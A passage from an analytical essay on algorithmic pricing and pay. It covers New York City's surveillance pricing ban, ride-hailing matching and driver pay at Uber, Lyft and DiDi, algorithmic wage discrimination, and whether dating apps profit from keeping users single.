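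Sellers can still offer some personalised discounts, such as those based solely on a customer's purchases from that seller. According to Fox Rothschild's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026), they have to disclose the conditions and offer the discount to everyone who meets them. They can't combine purchase records with browsing history or guesses about the customer.

The table applies these descriptions of the ban to practices discussed so far. In each case it assumes that no exemption applies.

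| Practice | Would New York City's ban apply? | Does the seller gain from a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a rider's fare because their phone is nearly dead | Probably | Mostly no, because the rider needs to get home |
| Lowering a price for someone whose browsing suggests that they are poor | Yes | No |
| Using someone's personal data to choose the crossed-out price they see | Probably | Yes, if it makes them overestimate the saving |
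| Varying prices at random | No | Not necessarily |
| Hiding fees from every buyer until the checkout | No | Yes, from many buyers |
| Ending every fare in 99 cents | No | Perhaps |

The ban therefore does not target the exploitation of a bias. It would prohibit some harmless prices while still allowing the practice with the best evidence of harm. The council cited Instacart's experiments in support of the ban, but they would probably have been legal under it if the company really did assign shoppers at random.

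There is still a good case for the ban. It is much easier for a regulator to check whether software uses personal data than to estimate what each customer would have paid without a mistake. People may also object to individual prices for reasons unrelated to mistakes, such as privacy or fairness. But the ban could be challenged in court. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that a federal judge recently blocked New York's ban on algorithmic rent-setting and treated pricing recommendations as commercial speech.

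Companies may also get similar results without personal data. Chen told Consumer Reports that many pricing systems now use information about behaviour and context, and don't necessarily need to identify the customer. For example, software could detect that people leaving bars at closing time rarely compare fares, and raise the fare for everyone on those streets. Every rider there would see the same price, including those too drunk to check another app.

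## What is documented about platforms that match people

A ride-hailing app sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, and chooses which driver to offer the trip to. A dating app similarly chooses whose profile to show. People can refuse in both cases, and each refusal becomes behaviour data.

### How a platform chooses who gets an offer

Offering each trip to the nearest free driver can increase total pickup time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two drivers, A and B. When a rider asks for a trip, B is two minutes away and A is three. A minute later a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total if the app has already sent B to the first rider, but 8 if it waits and sends A to the first rider and B to the second.

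Lyft collects requests for a few seconds, gives every possible pair of rider and driver a weight, and picks the set of pairs with the highest total weight. How the system treats drivers depends largely on which factors the company uses to set the weights.

In 2021 Lyft began using reinforcement learning to match drivers with riders. The software estimates how much a driver can expect to earn from a given place and time onwards, so it may favour a trip that ends where drivers are scarce. According to Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom worked at Lyft, the change let drivers serve millions more riders a year, brought in more than $30 million of extra annual revenue and benefited drivers too. The method uses a driver's location and local conditions but otherwise treats all drivers alike, so it can't learn which drivers will accept bad offers.

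DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, uses more information about individuals. Every two seconds, its software predicts for each possible pair of driver and passenger whether the driver will accept, whether either side will cancel and whether they will complete the trip. It builds the weights from these predictions. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to this system. A language model uses the past orders of groups of similar users to write several profiles of each group, and the system keeps the profiles that most improve the predictions. In a 14-day test in one city, the addition raised the total value of rides by 0.47% and the completion rate by 0.33%.

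These profiles can capture a driver's habit of avoiding certain areas. The driver may know that the traffic there is terrible, or may be wrong about the area. The habit predicts refusals in either case, so learning it makes the software more accurate. The software will then probably offer the driver fewer trips there. The driver may appreciate this, but one who is wrong about the area will never find out.

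A driver's record can also make them seem likely to accept jobs. *Liftago On-Demand Transport Dataset and Market Formation Algorithm Based on Machine Learning* (2016), which uses data from a Czech taxi app, found that a driver's past acceptance rate was the second most useful predictor of whether they would take the next job. *Ride Acceptance Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (Ashkrof, 2021), which reports a survey experiment with American and Dutch drivers, found that part-time and beginning drivers were more inclined to accept offers. A driver who accepts every job in their first month will therefore have a record that predicts they will keep accepting them.

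This matters more if the platform also sets pay individually. *The role of individual compensation and acceptance decisions in crowdsourced delivery* (2023) models a company that offers delivery jobs to occasional drivers and can use professional drivers instead. In one version, the probability that an occasional driver accepts a job is α + β × pay, where α measures how willing the driver is to take the job for almost nothing and β measures how much each extra dollar changes that probability.

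Suppose a company pays a professional $12 to do a job if an occasional driver refuses it, and each extra dollar offered to the driver raises the chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points (β = 0.05). The company's expected cost is lowest when it offers the driver 12/2 − α/(2β) dollars, where α is the driver's chance of accepting with no pay. A driver with an α of zero gets an offer of $6, while a driver with an α of 20% gets $4 because they are more willing. Kala (2025) compares this kind of pay with personalised prices, and neither calculation accounts for why people are willing.

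Uber has shown interest in using drivers' refusals of trips to target its offers. Its American drivers now see a trip's destination and pay before they accept. In February 2024 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that drivers' choices show some want long trips and others avoid the suburbs. According to Insider Monkey's *Uber Technologies, Inc. (NYSE:UBER) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, the company was now focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He also said that Uber had moved from flat rates to an estimate for every trip "based on the driver".

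Khosrowshahi's remarks seem to conflict with a 2021 letter in which Uber called the suggestion that it varied prices by profiling users "completely unfounded". But "based on the driver" could refer to the driver's location, and Khosrowshahi presented the targeting as good for both riders and drivers. A driver who likes airport trips would gain from getting more of them. The remarks don't show whether a driver who accepts low offers gets lower ones.

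### The audit of Uber in Britain

British law lets people request the data a company holds on them, and 258 Uber drivers did so through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to study more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

Uber used to calculate fares from distance and time and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and extended it to the rest of the country by the summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, so Uber's share differs from trip to trip.

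| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. Binns and colleagues adjusted them for inflation but did not subtract costs such as fuel and insurance.

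On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The mean take rate did not change, which supports Uber's claim that its cut has stayed stable. But Uber tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, and the mean counts every trip equally, so it understates Uber's share of total fares. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the mean take rate is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose from £8.47 to £11.70, although the earlier period included much of the pandemic.

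Drivers' pay fell by 14% if we count all the time they were logged in and available, as a British employment tribunal did, but by only 3% if we leave out waiting, as Uber does. Roughly four-fifths of the 14% fall therefore comes from drivers spending more of their time waiting, not from earning less while they drive. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

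Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those who did better tended to have slightly higher acceptance rates. This pattern would fit some drivers' suspicion that the app sends fewer jobs to people who refuse them, but it would also appear if drivers who accept more jobs spend less time waiting.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers could still predict their pay. They trained a model on each year's trips, using over 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and tested it on trips from later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips.

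This suggests that drivers' old rules of thumb stopped working. However, models trained on 2016 and 2017 data scored 0.68 and 0.79 on the same 2023 trips, so the new pay rules are probably not the whole explanation. The 2022 records, or the way the model used them, may be partly responsible. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay is still predictable for someone with enough data, but an individual driver has only their own trips to learn from.

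The sample is small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people who sign up with a campaign group may have had more trouble with the company than most drivers. Binns and colleagues also say that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The University of Oxford's press release, *Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), nevertheless states that dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings.

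Uber said it did not recognise the figures. In a statement quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), it said its British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that each gets a weekly breakdown of how Uber and the driver shared the money. The rise in total earnings doesn't contradict the audit, because the total can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer.

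A second study from June 2025, Len Sherman's *How Uber Became A Cash-Generating Machine*, links Uber's profits to its opaque algorithms. Sherman is an executive in residence at Columbia Business School. One would expect higher profits whether Uber was exploiting drivers' mistakes or had simply become better at bargaining with them.

### Bargaining power or a mistake

Drivers' pay can fall without anyone making a mistake. Uber doesn't pay drivers while they wait, so recruiting more of them costs it little and leaves each one with fewer trips. A driver who refuses a bad offer may then lose the job to someone else.

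*The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, collects the accounts of 11 platform workers. One, a London driver called Khurram, describes a 240-mile return job between Heathrow and Birmingham that paid £90. If fuel and wear cost 25 pence a mile, this leaves £30 for at least four hours of driving. Khurram's bargaining position is weak, but he hasn't misjudged the fares. He knows that many aren't worth taking after costs and feels forced to accept nearly all of them anyway because "someone else will".

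Other parts of the job could well lead drivers to make mistakes. Mehmet, another London driver in the report, says the app gives him about six seconds to accept or refuse. Some costs, such as wear on the car, also come long after the fare. The Californian group Rideshare Drivers United studied its members' records from late 2021 and estimated their average pay at $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. One of its leaders told Veena Dubal, a law professor, that none of the 65 drivers they met afterwards believed the figure until they worked through the numbers together.

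People who overestimate their pay by that much will probably accept some jobs they would otherwise refuse. But these drivers belonged to a campaign group, and the figure depends partly on how one values the benefits they would have had as employees.

Sharp argues that dynamic pay continually tests what workers will accept, and that it shifts risk onto them whether or not anyone designed a particular price to do so. That is plausible, but the accounts in the report mostly describe need and a lack of alternatives, not mistakes. Sharp also says that take rates "increased substantially" in the Oxford audit, but doesn't mention that the mean didn't change.

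An experiment could distinguish jobs that drivers accept by mistake from those they accept out of need. Uber could show a random half of its drivers an estimate of what each job pays after fuel, vehicle wear and the drive back. Suppose drivers normally accept 60% of jobs at a certain pay rate, but those who see the estimate accept 45%. About a quarter of the usual acceptances would then seem to be mistakes.

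This would still not show that the software had used those mistakes. Researchers would also need to find that drivers prone to them had been getting lower offers than other drivers at the same time and place. The two groups would have to be equally willing to work once they knew the true pay, because otherwise one group's greater need for work could explain the difference in offers. A drivers' group could run the first half of this experiment with its own app, but the second half requires records of what Uber offered to many other drivers.

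Sharp calls for clearer employment status, a right for unions to pool workers' data, and an end to dynamic pay. Pooled data would help with the second half of the experiment. A ban on dynamic pay would not require proof that drivers had made mistakes, but it would also stop platforms from paying more for hard-to-fill jobs.

### Prompts that aim at a known bias

Some of what drivers see was clearly designed by people who had psychology in mind. In April 2017 Noam Scheiber reported in the New York Times article *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons* that Uber employed hundreds of social scientists and data scientists, and had tried video game techniques to influence where, when and how long people drove. Drivers who tried to log off might see a message that they were $10 short of earning $330 and be asked whether they were sure they wanted to stop. Susser and colleagues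 chose not to call such prompts manipulative.

Uber also sent drivers their next trip before they had finished the current one. Scheiber compared this to Netflix starting the next episode automatically. Sending trips early shortens the wait for passengers and drivers, but it also removes the natural moment to stop and makes carrying on the default. Uber replied that drivers could stop work by tapping a button. After drivers complained, it had also added a way to pause new requests.

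The earnings prompt could exploit people who work until they reach a daily target. Suppose a driver can earn $30 an hour on busy days and $15 on slow ones, and always stops at $240. The driver works 8 hours on a busy day and 16 on a slow one, earning $480 over the two days. Working 12 hours on each day would earn $540 for the same total time.

Economists have argued for decades about whether drivers stop work once they reach an income target for the day. In 1997 Colin Camerer and three colleagues found that New York taxi drivers worked shorter days when hourly earnings were high, as the target theory predicts. In 2015 Henry Farber used much more complete records from the same city and found that most drivers worked longer when they could earn more. New drivers who didn't do this tended either to learn or to quit. Also in 2015, Keith Chen and Michael Sheldon, both then at Uber, found that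 Uber drivers extended their sessions when surge pricing raised their pay. But a 2021 study by Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found that money earned recently in a shift made taxi drivers more likely to stop, while money earned earlier had little effect.

Dubal (2023), in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, reports that the drivers in her research organised their work mainly around income targets. This is compatible with Farber's results, because drivers may plan around the rent and still work longer on a good night, and because Dubal spent most of her time with people who depended heavily on the work.

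Even for a driver with a fixed earnings target, the prompt isn't always harmful. On a busy day, this driver would stop too early, so a message that keeps them on the road might raise their earnings per hour. On a slow day, they already work too long, and the message makes that mistake worse. To say which effect was larger, we would need to know when Uber showed the prompt and what drivers earned afterwards.

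The prompt is poor evidence that exploitation can happen by accident, whatever its effect, because somebody chose to mention the target and wrote the message. Lyft faced a similar choice more openly. According to Scheiber, consultants tested two ways of persuading its drivers to move from quiet shifts to busy ones. Telling drivers how much they were losing by staying on quiet shifts worked better than telling them how much they could gain by switching. Lyft decided not to use the more effective message, though an automatic system that maximised hours at busy times would have adopted it.

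### Algorithmic wage discrimination

Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data such as location, behaviour and demand. The definition covers how the company assigns jobs as well as what it pays for them, because waiting an hour between trips lowers a driver's hourly earnings whatever each trip pays. A company can meet the definition without using drivers' mistakes or even intending to treat drivers differently.

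The evidence comes from more than eight years of research among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising for better conditions, mainly around San Francisco. Drivers told Dubal that people in the same area saw different surge bonuses. They also described "quests", which might pay $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. Not every driver was offered a quest, and the bonus varied among those who were.

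In 2023 two brothers who both drove for Uber opened the app in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs at slightly different pay. They could only guess at the reason, according to WFDD (2023). A test this small can't show whether the pay difference had anything to do with the brothers themselves.

Many drivers suspect that Uber sends them rides less often as they get close to a bonus. This suspicion came up 28 times in Dubal's interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022. A driver called Domingo had completed 95 of the 96 rides he needed for $100 and then waited 45 minutes in a busy area for the last one. He said he had no way to check whether the app had done this deliberately.

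A long wait is much more memorable when $100 depends on it, so some drivers would probably have this suspicion even if the app ignored bonuses. Researchers could settle the matter with records like those in the British audit, by comparing the waits of drivers who are one ride short of a bonus with those of other drivers nearby at the same hour.

If the suspicion is right, Domingo could complain of unfair treatment, but waiting was not a mistake, since one more ride was worth over $100 to him. A bias would matter earlier in the week, if drivers accepted quests because they overestimated their chances of finishing them.

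A quest could also be partly designed and partly optimised. A person could invent a bonus for 100 rides, and software could then learn which drivers will work the most extra hours for the least money. If the most responsive drivers are the ones who misjudge their chances of earning it, the software will target them without anyone having chosen to. Dubal's account makes this easy to imagine, but drivers' reports can't show how Uber assigns its bonuses.

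Dubal found that drivers who depended most on the work often compared it to gambling. They complained about a "casino culture" and tried to guess the logic of a system that kept changing. Unpredictable rewards might keep people driving for longer than they would otherwise choose. But pay can also be unpredictable because demand is, so the drivers' comparison alone isn't enough to show whether the software has learned to use uncertainty to keep them working.

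Dubal proposes a ban that workers could not waive. She doubts that more transparency would be enough, because the formulas change constantly and a driver who understood them would still have little power to object. Neither argument depends on drivers being biased.

### Dating apps and the customer who leaves

Dating apps usually lose a paying customer when that person finds a lasting partner. Match Group, an American company that owns Tinder, Hinge and Match.com, earns nearly all of its revenue from users' subscriptions and other purchases.

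Suppose an app charges $20 a month. With its best matching method, each month 10% of subscribers find a partner and leave, and 5% give up. The average subscription lasts 6.7 months and brings in $133. With a weaker method, 4% find a partner and 8% give up, so the average subscription lasts 8.3 months and brings in $167. The weaker method would win an A/B test on revenue per subscriber, although it halves the share who eventually find a partner, from two-thirds to one-third.

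This result depends on how long disappointed people keep paying. If 12% of them cancelled each month instead of 8%, the weaker method would bring in only $125. So the app profits from weak matching if subscribers are slow to recognise that it isn't working, for example because they overestimate their chances. It could also profit from subscribers who make no such mistake but have no better alternative. The example leaves out reputation, which matters because happy couples tell their friends how they met.

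Yue Wu, Kaifu Zhang and V. Padmanabhan make a more general version of this argument in *Matchmaker Competition and Technology Provision* (2018). Better matching makes people willing to pay more, but it also helps them find partners and leave. Data from a real platform suggest that this conflict isn't always severe. In *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (2024), Musa Eren Celdir, Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang studied more than 240,000 users and found that the platform recommended popular people more often. They conclude that a platform can raise both its revenue and its users' chances of finding a dating partner. However, matching on an app is very different from forming a lasting relationship, and only a lasting relationship reliably ends a subscription.

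In February 2024 six users sued Match Group in a federal court in California. They alleged that it had deliberately given its apps addictive, game-like features that keep people swiping and paying, while advertising the apps as a way to find relationships. Match said that the lawsuit had "zero merit", that its business did not depend on advertising or engagement, and that it tries to get people on dates and off its apps.

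The company's point about advertising is fair, since it doesn't need people to spend hours looking at adverts, but it does need them to renew their subscriptions. Jonathan Badeen, one of Tinder's founders, said in the 2018 documentary *Swiped* that the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments with pigeons had partly inspired swiping. Skinner had shown that animals keep pressing a lever or pecking at a disc when rewards arrive unpredictably. If the lawsuit's account is right, the addictive features were intentional. That would not show that a matching algorithm had learned by itself to keep people single.

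American regulators have concentrated on how Match sells subscriptions. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Match.com had emailed non-paying users about messages from apparent admirers whom it already suspected of fraud. Users had to subscribe to read the messages. The FTC said that nearly 500,000 people had subscribed within a day of receiving such an email between June 2016 and May 2018. It also alleged that Match held back suspicious messages sent to subscribers, which would mean that the company could distinguish those messages from ordinary ones.

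Match said that the FTC had misrepresented internal emails and relied on "cherry-picked data". In 2022 a judge dismissed the claims about fraudulent messages, because American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users write. In August 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million to settle the rest of the case, which concerned a misleading guarantee, locked accounts and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. The emails to users, if the FTC described them correctly, took advantage of what users didn't know. Making subscriptions hard to cancel is closer to exploiting a bias, as with Amazon's Prime subscriptions.

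To find out whether matching itself favours retention, researchers would need to give one group of users recommendations chosen for long subscriptions and another group recommendations chosen for lasting relationships. Hinge already collects some of the necessary data. Since 2018 it has asked users whether they met a match in person and whether they would like to see them again, and it says it uses the answers to improve its recommendations. These answers are a much better measure of what people want than swipes. But a second date is only an early sign of success, and someone who has many promising first dates but no relationship will keep paying.
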